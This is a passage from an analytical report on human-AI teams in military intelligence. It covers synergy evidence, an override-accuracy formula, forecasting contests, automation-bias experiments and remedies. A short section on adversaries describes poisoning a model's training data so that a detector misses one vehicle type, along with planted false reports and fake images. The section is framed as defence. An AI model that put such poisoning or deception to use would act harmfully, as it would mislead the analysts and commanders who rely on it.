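All the scored trials used AI that is now old. Nitzl and colleagues submitted their article in December 2024, and deepCOM's name-finder was based on a type of language model that Google published in 2018. The staff college's agents ran on the equivalent of GPT-4.1, and software teams built the DASH tools in about two weeks. Models have improved a great deal since. In early 2026, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton had three faculty panels give ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the oral examination that senior officers take at the end of their course (*Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, 2026). All four passed without having seen the core course materials, and today's models are even stronger.

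The particular failures in these trials may therefore be out of date. A current model is much more likely to answer "none" when the sources contain nothing relevant, and anyone with the 50 German articles could check this in an afternoon. The missing maps at the staff college were also due to how the students had set up their agents, and Noll's group was already having Claude produce slides and spreadsheets. The German finding that AI helps less with complex questions needs the most caution, because it was statistically weak and concerned a search tool that was not designed to build an argument.

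The trials' findings about people are likely to last longer. Officers forget details under pressure, ask a colleague before they ask a machine, and turn to AI mostly for subjects they do not know. These habits do not depend on which model they have, although better tools could change some of them. For example, the soldiers who abandoned the highlighted names might well use a version that labelled them correctly. Better models may also make checking harder, because a reviewer will find it difficult to stay alert if a tool makes only one subtle mistake in 200 reports.

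New research could test current tools on harder analytical work. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, set up the REASON programme to build software that suggests missing evidence and rival explanations while an analyst drafts a report. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects practical advice on running randomised trials of people working with AI. The German experiment would be far more informative with one more group, in which a current model answered the questions with no soldier involved. If the model matched the seven experts by itself, the soldiers' 59 percent gain would matter less than whether their changes made the model's answers better or worse.

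## When does a person with AI do better than either alone?

Adding AI to a person's work can bring two kinds of improvement, and claims about centaur teams often confuse them. Augmentation means the team does better than the person alone, while synergy means it does better than either the person or the machine alone. The German soldiers' 59 percent gain was augmentation. It may also have been synergy, but nobody scored the software by itself. Augmentation may be enough where the law or a commander requires a person to decide. But Kasparov's conclusion from freestyle chess was about synergy, as is any claim that a centaur will beat a fully automated rival.

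### What happens when experimenters add a person

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment scored people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task, such as classifying images. The paper compares results across tasks using Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

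Teams beat people working alone by 0.64, a clear case of augmentation. But they fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 0.39. In the average experiment, then, using only the stronger member would have been better. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how military centaurs are supposed to work.

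Teams did worse than their better member by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options. They did better by 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image, but there were only 34 results of this kind and the gain could be due to chance. An intelligence report involves both kinds of task, because an analyst has to draft paragraphs, for example about the brigade's fuel trucks, and also judge whether the brigade is preparing an attack, an exercise or a feint.

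Who was better alone mattered even more. The team beat both the people and the AI by 0.46 when the people were better alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One study shows the difference with two tasks in which the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time. People identified birds in photographs correctly 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews only 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

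Most of those experiments predate modern chatbots. For generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search and read the literature, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost all of them new. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of their better member, this time by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone, and humans checked just 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have misread some. Even so, the same pattern in a nearly separate set of studies is good evidence that better AI does not produce synergy automatically. It also weakens a hopeful sign in the earlier data, where, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, the loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023.

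#### Why some teams did better

In the 2026 data, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead to follow up, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

Feedback may also matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after a case. When people had both this feedback and explanations from the AI, teams tended to beat their better member, by about 0.3, though the range included zero. When they had explanations without feedback, teams fell short by 0.31. No experiment varied the feedback itself, so it may not have caused the difference. If it did, that is a problem for analysts,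 who may wait months to learn whether a judgement was right.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) makes the best recent case for synergy. It analyses data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o alone was right 71 percent of the time. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, to roughly 80 percent. Even a weak model that scored 39 percent alone raised their accuracy by 16 points. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself.

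Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice from an AI and could not reply to it. People with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation may explain the contrast, since it lets a person ask for the reasoning and challenge a step, but the tasks and AI systems also differed. Skill at working with the AI was partly separate from skill at answering the questions, so an agency cannot assume that its best analysts will make the best centaurs.

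### The override condition

A little algebra explains much of this pattern. Suppose a machine is right with probability a, and a person checks every answer. The person wrongly overrides a share f of the correct answers, and finds and fixes a share r of the wrong ones. The team is right when the machine was right and the person left its answer alone, or when the machine was wrong and the person corrected it:

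team accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)r

The team's gain over the machine's own accuracy, a, is (1 − a)r − af. The person therefore improves on the machine only if r/f is greater than a/(1 − a). This threshold rises steeply as the machine improves, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil. The table shows results at increasing levels of machine accuracy for a person who fixes 40 percent of errors (r = 0.40) and spoils 5 percent of correct answers (f = 0.05).

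| Machine's accuracy alone | r/f needed to break even | Team's accuracy with r = 0.4 and f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 73% |
| 73% | 2.7 | 80% |
| 89% | 8 | 89% |
| 95% | 19 | 92% |
| 99% | 99 | 94% |

The person is equally skilled in every row, but adding them raises the 73 percent machine's score by seven points and lowers the 95 percent machine's score by almost three.

We can also use the formula to work backwards from the results of the two tasks above. In the bird task, the machine alone was 73 percent accurate and people working with it reached 90 percent, so they must have fixed at least 63 percent of its errors, and more if they changed any correct labels to wrong ones. In the hotel review task, if people fixed 40 percent of the machine's errors, they must also have changed about 20 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones.

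In practice, r and f change when the machine changes. Developers tend to remove the obvious errors first, and a person is less likely to notice the ones that remain, so r will probably fall. A person who notices an error may also fail to correct it. With five possible enemy plans, an analyst who correctly rejects the machine's choice may still pick the wrong one of the other four.

#### Costly errors and selective checks

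The formula counts every error equally, but a commander would not. Suppose software labels vehicles for an artillery unit. An analyst who wrongly rejects a real rocket launcher may delay a strike, while one who catches a bus labelled as a launcher may save its passengers. With the 95 percent machine and the same analyst, checking is worthwhile if the errors the analyst catches are more than about 2.4 times as harmful as the errors the analyst introduces. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about medicine and bail decisions, where rare errors can do great harm.

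The analyst can also check fewer answers. Suppose the 95 percent machine flags a fifth of its answers as doubtful, and is right on 79 percent of those and 99 percent of the rest. If the analyst reviews everything, the team is right 92 percent of the time. If the analyst reviews only the flagged answers, it is right 96 percent of the time, better than the machine alone. This works only if the flags pick out the weaker answers, and mistakes in the unflagged answers still get through. A unit that uses the labels for targeting may therefore want a person to check every one, even if average accuracy falls.

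### Chess after 2005

Chess has a long record of machines overtaking their human partners, and even in the best years of freestyle chess, the evidence that human-computer teams played better than computers alone was mixed. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a 2013 chess engine to grade games from eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008 and from computer-only events of the same period. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often their moves matched the engine's choice, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'.

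People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. According to ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, comparing the best human with an engine stopped making sense after 2005, but people still researched openings with engines. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) gives an example from Edwards's own games. Engines recommended castling, which would win a pawn, but Edwards saw that his opponent could then block the position and draw. He moved a rook instead and reached a winning endgame that lay too far ahead for the engines of the time to calculate.

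Engines based on neural networks have since removed most of these chances. Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence championship with only two more wins than losses, and one win came from an opponent's clerical error. The next championship began in 2022 and had produced 126 draws and no wins when a player described it in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating*. If perfect play leads to a draw, a helpful player and a useless one will get the same result, so draws alone don't prove that people add nothing. But a person who could still find errors in a top engine's play should win occasionally.

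Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes how software has taken over even the choice between engines, which Scharre had listed among the human player's tasks. At least in slow games, people therefore kept improving the engines' play for well over a decade after the engines had surpassed them, and then their help faded. Intelligence may not follow the same course, since chess has fixed rules and an engine can practise against itself millions of times. Intelligence also lacks the clear results of a chess game, so an agency could fail to notice when its analysts stop helping.

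### Forecasting world events

Geopolitical forecasting is closer to an analyst's work, and its results can be scored. The research agency IARPA ran a Hybrid Forecasting Competition that ended in May 2020. One entry, SAGE, let people consult machine models and then combined human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to forecasters with better records and correcting for overconfidence. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Ward and Galstyan, 2024) reports on 1,085 users and 398 real questions. IARPA credits the programme with a 10 percent gain in accuracy over a human-only baseline. This is augmentation, meaning the hybrids beat people working alone, but the comparison does not show whether they also beat the best machine.

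Language models have helped in a similar way. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave some forecasters an assistant designed to offer high-quality advice and others one designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often such events usually happen). They found that the assistants made people more accurate, again compared with people who lacked such help.

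Since then, the machines have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio: the probability the bots gave to what happened, divided by the probability the professionals gave it. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20 on average, which is what they would get for giving 41 percent to an event that the professionals put at 50 percent and that then occurred. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25. By summer the score was −0.26, equivalent to giving such an event 49.9 percent when the professionals gave it 50 (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

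A gap that small could easily be chance, but the contest does not prove that the teams are equal. The plausible range for the spring result was −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a modest human lead. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot in the summer.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. One system ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has relied on a statistical adjustment since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with an old human record. Good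 Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. The Metaculus contest largely answers it, because the professionals and the bots forecast the same questions at about the same time, and the result was similar.

In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment says it wants superforecasters and AI to work together. These contests neither support nor refute that proposal, because they score people against machines. Adding a third team of professionals working with the best bots would test it. The older hybrid results are a poor guide because the machines in them were much weaker.

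### Can machines reason beyond precedent?

Many officers believe that people will always be able to handle unprecedented situations that machines cannot. Wilcox and Metcalf base their version of this claim partly on an exercise at the US Army War College on 1 July 2025, in which student strategists had to develop a US policy response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The students used Donovan, a system from Scale AI, and ended with a proposal far less aggressive than its first recommendation. The lead facilitator then remarked that they had left out Taiwan. Taiwan did not appear in the scenario, the students' papers or Donovan's output.

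Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason abductively, by which they mean drawing inferences about a new problem. They believe no prompt can overcome this limit, because the models are designed to predict from past observations. They describe their evidence as anecdotal.

The exercise is a poor test of the claim. Taiwan is among the most discussed subjects in US-China relations, so raising it required remembering it rather than having a new idea. The students, who had the abilities that the machine supposedly lacks, also missed it. A facilitator who had watched earlier classes noticed the omission, which is a good argument for having an experienced reviewer. The exercise also involved only one system, which ran on GPT-4o, now a very old model, in a wargame later that month.

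AI's 2026 results in mathematics contradict the general claim. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) explains that the project gives AI systems research problems that mathematicians have solved without publishing the solutions, so a model cannot simply recall the answer. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in June the best model solved six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and that on the same day other mathematicians announced a proof of a more general version, made without AI.

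The forecaster de Neufville had doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of knowledge, but by August had dropped that objection because they had solved important open problems in mathematics (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the reasoning does not depend on that.

In mathematics, a model can try a thousand bad ideas and keep the one that works, because a mathematician can check a proof step by step. Nobody can check a theory about an enemy general's plans that way. The 2026 results therefore show that models aren't confined to precedent by design, but they don't show that a model's judgement of an unprecedented crisis will be sound. The forecasting contests are better evidence on that point, and humans have lost almost all of their lead over models in them.

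### Secrets, customers and independent errors

An analyst may still improve on a very good machine by having information the machine lacks. Suppose a source's handler tells the analyst in person that the brigade's fuel trucks are empty. The analyst can then correct the machine's forecast without being a better forecaster. In the formula, secret information raises r. It can also raise f, if analysts give a report too much weight because it is secret. An agency could remove this advantage by giving the machine the same report, but some of it will last, because agencies restrict their most sensitive sources to a few named people and may keep software out as well.

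The formula leaves out the benefit of knowing the customer. A commander who asks whether the brigade will attack within three days may really need to know whether to move the reserve tonight. An analyst who understands this can change the question to one whose answer the commander can use. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that people excel at subtasks involving context and emotional intelligence, while AI does better at repetitive or data-heavy ones. A machine could learn much about a commander from past questions and briefings, but it will miss a worry that the commander mentions only in the corridor.

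People may also make different mistakes from machines. In a word-guessing experiment, *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* found that mixed groups of people and AI beat groups of only people or only AI. Combining different AI systems reproduced only some of the benefit. Combining forecasting bots also had limited benefits. In the spring contest, Metaculus found that the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals and that teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger teams did worse, partly because they included weaker bots.

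A team can use such differences by combining the two estimates instead of letting the analyst overrule the machine. Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when researchers combine independent human and AI judgements statistically. Suppose neither the analyst nor the machine consistently estimates too high or too low, their errors are independent, and the analyst's typical error is twice the machine's. The best weighted average gives the analyst a weight of one fifth, and its mean squared error is 20 percent lower than the machine's, so even a clearly weaker analyst can help. A simple average would raise that error to 25 percent above the machine's, so the team needs a record of past forecasts to set the weights.

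The benefit shrinks as the analyst's and the machine's errors become more correlated. In this example, once the correlation reaches 0.5, the best weight for the analyst's estimate is zero. To reduce the correlation, the analyst should record an estimate before seeing the machine's and use some evidence that the software did not select.

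## When do analysts trust the machine too much or too little?

An analyst's estimate improves the team's answer only if the analyst also gives the machine's estimate the right weight. Appropriate reliance means accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In the override formula, an analyst who trusts the machine too much corrects too few of its errors, and one who trusts it too little changes too many of its correct answers to wrong ones. An analyst can make both mistakes in a single shift because they have different causes.

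### Four mechanisms

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the analyst accepts something false, such as the label "bridge-layer" on a photograph of a crane. In an error of omission, the analyst overlooks a real bridge-layer because the software raised no alert. According to War on the Rocks (2026), a commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the recommended one. It also describes a separate problem that is harder to notice, in which software that sorts the material first can remove options before the commander knows there was a choice.

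Analysts trust the machine too much partly because correcting it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. An agency therefore encourages automation bias if it lets analysts accept a draft with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it. Career concerns may also lead people to defer to the machine. An article for the Modern War Institute points out that a commander who follows their own judgement and is wrong may look reckless, while one who followed the AI can say that they used the most advanced tool available.

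Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, even after finding fault with it. Working alone, an analyst might put the chance of the brigade attacking at 20 percent. If the same analyst first read a draft that gives 70 percent, they might find two weak sources in it and still settle on 50.

Wilcox and Metcalf describe what looks like anchoring in a wargame about the Pacific at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. Because of problems in earlier games, the organisers had discouraged a team from using generative AI at the outset. As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked the Donovan system for a solution. Its plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The players realised this thirty minutes into the game, yet one of them still deferred to the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say this delayed the necessary changes and nearly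 made the team lose. They call this evidence anecdotal too. People also cling to flawed plans that colleagues wrote, and no second team received the same plan from a person, so the game cannot show how much it mattered that a machine wrote the plan.

Fluent prose can also make weak evidence look strong. If a model turns one second-hand report of fuel trucks into a smooth paragraph about the brigade's "logistical preparations", a reader may not notice that there is only one source. Pfaff, a researcher at the US National Intelligence University, argued in June 2026 that earlier technology mostly changed what analysts had to read, whereas a generative model also frames the problem and proposes hypotheses. Pfaff warned that analysts may give too much weight to its output because the language is confident and well structured. When they share the result, they may spread an illusion of understanding,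 because the explanation is coherent even if nobody has understood the brigade. Pfaff also expects such tools to pull analysts towards mainstream interpretations and to reduce the exchanges with mentors through which junior analysts learn to think.

Pfaff supports the argument with theory and earlier literature, including a 2010 review of complacency with older automation, but with no new experiment. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) offers some support, citing research on knowledge work in which fluent AI help gave people a strong sense of understanding but they learned the least. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that confident language worsens automation bias but found no study that had tested this directly. The German soldiers with AI were no more confident than the others, but their search tool did not write long arguments. A direct test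 would be cheap. Two groups of analysts could receive the same evidence and conclusion, one in polished paragraphs and the other in rough notes, and researchers could compare the probabilities they assign.

The fourth mechanism is rejecting a tool after one visible error, as the German soldiers did when they abandoned the name-finder that labelled people as places. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites earlier research in which people distrusted a normally reliable system once it had failed. Whether this is a mistake depends on the tool's record. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new tool is poor (right 60 percent of the time) and a 90 percent chance that it is good (right 95 percent of the time). If its first answer is wrong, the chance that it is poor rises to 47 percent, and caution is sensible. If the error comes after ten correct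 answers, that chance is below 1 percent, but an analyst who has not counted the correct answers will remember only the error.

### Experiments with advice

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on AI advice in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received advice and could then change it. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

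Respondents changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate what they know. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers over 25 percent of the time on AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those who got all of them right.

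"Background" here means knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it, so the curve is weak evidence about expertise in intelligence. Its upper end is also uncertain, because only 25 respondents answered both AI quiz questions correctly. The measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The average respondent got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so had good reason to take advice.

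*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, the first in a laboratory and the second online, on how people respond to worthless advice from a robot. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say whether it had been an enemy or a civilian. The robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

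| Result | First experiment (135 people) | Second experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed their answer after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

People also reversed their decisions about the missile in more than 60 percent of disagreements, although the robot had told them that it could be wrong. Its appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants changed their identification 67.9 percent of the time when a talkative humanoid disagreed, and 65.1 percent when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. People who thought the robot was more intelligent deferred to it more.

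When the robot agreed, people who kept their answers became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement was random and so was no evidence that they were right. This may be the more dangerous effect for an analyst, because disagreement at least gives a reason to recheck the answer.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures. The participants came from a university and an online pool, and they never learned who had been right. They also had to rely on memory, whereas an analyst can usually reopen the photograph. Someone who half-remembers a mark has some reason to defer to a partner that seems competent, but the participants were wrong to assume a competence that nobody had demonstrated.

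### Soldiers, cadets and analysts

People with military training seem to be more careful with AI advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. After adjusting for practice scores and background in AI, they found that the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent. Training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The timing may also explain it, because the civilians took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT had made most people familiar with AI's mistakes, and the cadets took it in 2025.

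Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that under-trust was far more common than over-trust. That figure is probably too high, because their analysis appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. It covers 516 cadet rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would be counted as having rejected correct advice.

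Trusting a machine too little can lead to deaths. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

The largest study of military personnel also found under-trust. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from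 the system, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap.

This is good evidence that soldiers don't simply approve whatever a machine recommends, although Shereshevsky warns that it is a single study. But soldiers can approve fewer of a machine's targets without being able to tell which ones are wrong. An officer who refused one recommendation in ten at random would look cautious and still approve 90 percent of the wrong ones.

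Other work suggests that advice can matter more than who gives it. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets trained for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then faced a dilemma about soldiers' and civilians' lives. When the adviser urged them to minimise total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answers, and the share was almost the same for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then urged the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. Some may have changed their minds regardless of the advice, since the study had no comparison group that reconsidered without it. Still, Tossell and colleagues sensibly recommend that an AI adviser present competing considerations together, and a team could present rival explanations of the brigade in the same way.

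The closest study to everyday intelligence work comes from Britain's National Crime Agency. Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, tracked the eye movements and mouse clicks of six analysts using a tool that ranks sexual offences by how likely it is that the same person committed them. The analysts used the rankings selectively and often checked them against a table of the offenders' behaviour that does not depend on the AI's predictions. Careful analysts should work this way, but the study examined usability rather than accuracy. The screen also showed only the top 20 offences, which always included at least one linked offence, so the experiment could not show whether the analysts would have missed a linked offence ranked outside the top 20.

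#### Why do the results differ?

The participants' stake in the task explains some of the disagreement between studies of automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and no bias in four. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake. Where experts did work that matched their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent.

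Expertise gives only partial protection, however. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Analysts may therefore be most likely to trust a tool too much after it has worked well for months.

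Pressure and fatigue also affect reliance. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, the AI's advice led them to correct a wrong judgement 29 times and to abandon a right one 38 times. Time pressure did not make them abandon right judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. A duty analyst's "high confidence" may therefore be less reliable at four in the morning than at noon.

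### When an enemy wants the team to be wrong

The errors in all these experiments were accidental, random or planted, and no adversary chose them. An enemy will try to cause errors where they do the most harm, so a tool's score in ordinary tests is likely to overstate how well it performs against deception.

An enemy can exploit the search for corroboration. If it gives the same false story about the brigade to three people who talk to foreign intelligence services, software that counts reports will find three in agreement. Searching for more evidence may not help. Kamali and colleagues cite research in which searching online to check a false story made people more likely to believe it, and evidence that false information still influences people after they accept a correction. An analyst who discovers a planted report should therefore redo the estimate from the remaining evidence, and have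 the model do the same in a new session without the report.

Manipulated images can cause disruption even when people check them. Kamali and colleagues describe an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster, which appeared on social media after a minor earthquake in December 2025. The operator stopped trains until inspectors had looked at the bridge, delaying 32 services. The inspection was the right response, but an enemy could use a series of such pictures to keep drones and analysts busy. Automatic detectors are only a partial defence. The leading open-source detectors scored between 0.41 and 0.77 on a test where 1 is perfect, and ordinary cropping or compression makes them less accurate. It is usually safer to establish where a picture came from and, as with decoys, to check a second sensor.

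Poisoned data is harder for an analyst to detect, because the enemy has tampered with the material the model learns from or searches. For example, a detector trained on mislabelled photographs may miss one type of vehicle every time, and nothing in the day's reports will show why. Protection depends mainly on the team's maintainer, who needs to know where the data came from, limit who can change it, and test the model on cases the enemy could not have influenced.

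#### Many analysts, one error

A shared model makes any of these deceptions more effective. Suppose nine analysts judge the brigade's purpose separately, and each is wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only about 2 percent of the time. If all nine instead adopt the answer of a model that is wrong 10 percent of the time, each analyst is more accurate, but the majority is wrong five times as often, and nobody dissents to warn the commander. Real analysts read many of the same reports, so their errors are not fully independent and the 2 percent is probably too low. Still, agreement among nine users of one model should count as roughly one opinion, even if they work for different agencies.

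### Remedies

Writing down a judgement before seeing the machine's has the most experimental support, although much of that support comes from low-stakes tasks. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that forced people to think for themselves reduced over-reliance. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which covers face-matching experiments, describes the evidence for deciding first as preliminary.

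Analysts can still defer too readily to the machine after deciding first. Holbrook's participants all gave their own answer before the robot spoke, and still abandoned it in most disagreements. The War College team also began without AI. An unsure person will easily give up an answer recorded without reasons, so the analyst should write down the reasons too and change the estimate only for a specific piece of evidence. For example, the analyst might move from 20 percent to 40 because the machine's draft cites an intercept they had missed, but should not do so because the draft sounds confident.

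*Trusting the Tool* cites studies in which explanations of the machine's reasons increased over-reliance, and others in which they reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. Kahn and colleagues say that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. In the Israeli experiments, explanations made participants more willing to accept the system's recommendations, which helps only if the recommendations are right. A link that opens the original photograph at the right spot makes checking easy, so it is more useful to the brigade than three paragraphs on why the model predicts an attack.

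Statements of uncertainty need similar care. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" as when it was described as still in testing. But the experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random under both labels, so the result shows that labels influence people but not that they improve decisions. A confidence score that nobody has checked could mislead an analyst in the same way.

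There is less direct evidence for using a second model. Pfaff recommends combining several models with human judgement so that analysts do not all converge on one answer, but does not test this. A second model may also follow the first one's conclusion. *Trusting the Tool* examines that risk in language models that look for security flaws in software and receive another program's findings. The second model should therefore produce its answer before it receives the first one's conclusion.

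No one seems to have published a trial of a challenger working against an AI's intelligence draft. The idea is still reasonable, because a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs promoted critical engagement and independent verification. The challenger can also become anchored to the draft, so they should read some of the original reports first.

No trial has tested planting known errors as a remedy in intelligence either, though researchers use such errors to measure over-reliance. Suppose a tool makes one serious error in 200 reports and a reviewer reads 20 reports a day. The reviewer will see a real error only about once every ten working days. If the team adds one false detail to every twentieth report, the reviewer will see a planted error each day. After 40 days, a reviewer who has caught 30 of the 40 planted errors has a catch rate of 75 percent, with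 a plausible range of about 59 to 87 percent. The planted errors should be as subtle as the tool's real ones, or the catch rate will overstate how well the reviewer finds real errors. Someone outside the review also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove each one before the report leaves the cell.

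## How would analysts be trained?

A reviewer can catch a planted error only if they know what a sound report looks like. Analysts have mostly learned this as juniors, by sorting reports, labelling images and writing first drafts, and AI is taking over much of that work. Training therefore has to replace this lost practice as well as teach analysts to use the tools.

### What does an analyst need to know?

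Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, argues that every all-source analyst needs "AI literacy", meaning the ability to answer three sets of questions about AI tools rather than the skill to build or operate them. What kinds of question can the tool answer, and do they include the commander's? Was the tool trained on data similar enough to the data at hand? Does the output describe something, predict it or identify its cause? For example, a detector trained on summer photographs of deserts may be a poor guide to a snowy riverbank, and it cannot show why a bridge-layer is there.

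Ellison also distinguishes AI-facilitated outputs from AI-generated ones. An AI-facilitated output, such as a vehicle count, is one that analysts could produce themselves given the time. They need only modest training to use it and can check it by counting a sample by hand. An AI-generated output draws on patterns that analysts might never find alone, so it is much harder to evaluate.

A language model's account of why the brigade is at the river fits this scheme badly. It would seem to need only the lighter training because an analyst could write it, but checking it takes almost as long as writing it. Checking time would be a better guide to how much training an output requires. Ellison's essay is an argument based on earlier reports and does not test a training course.

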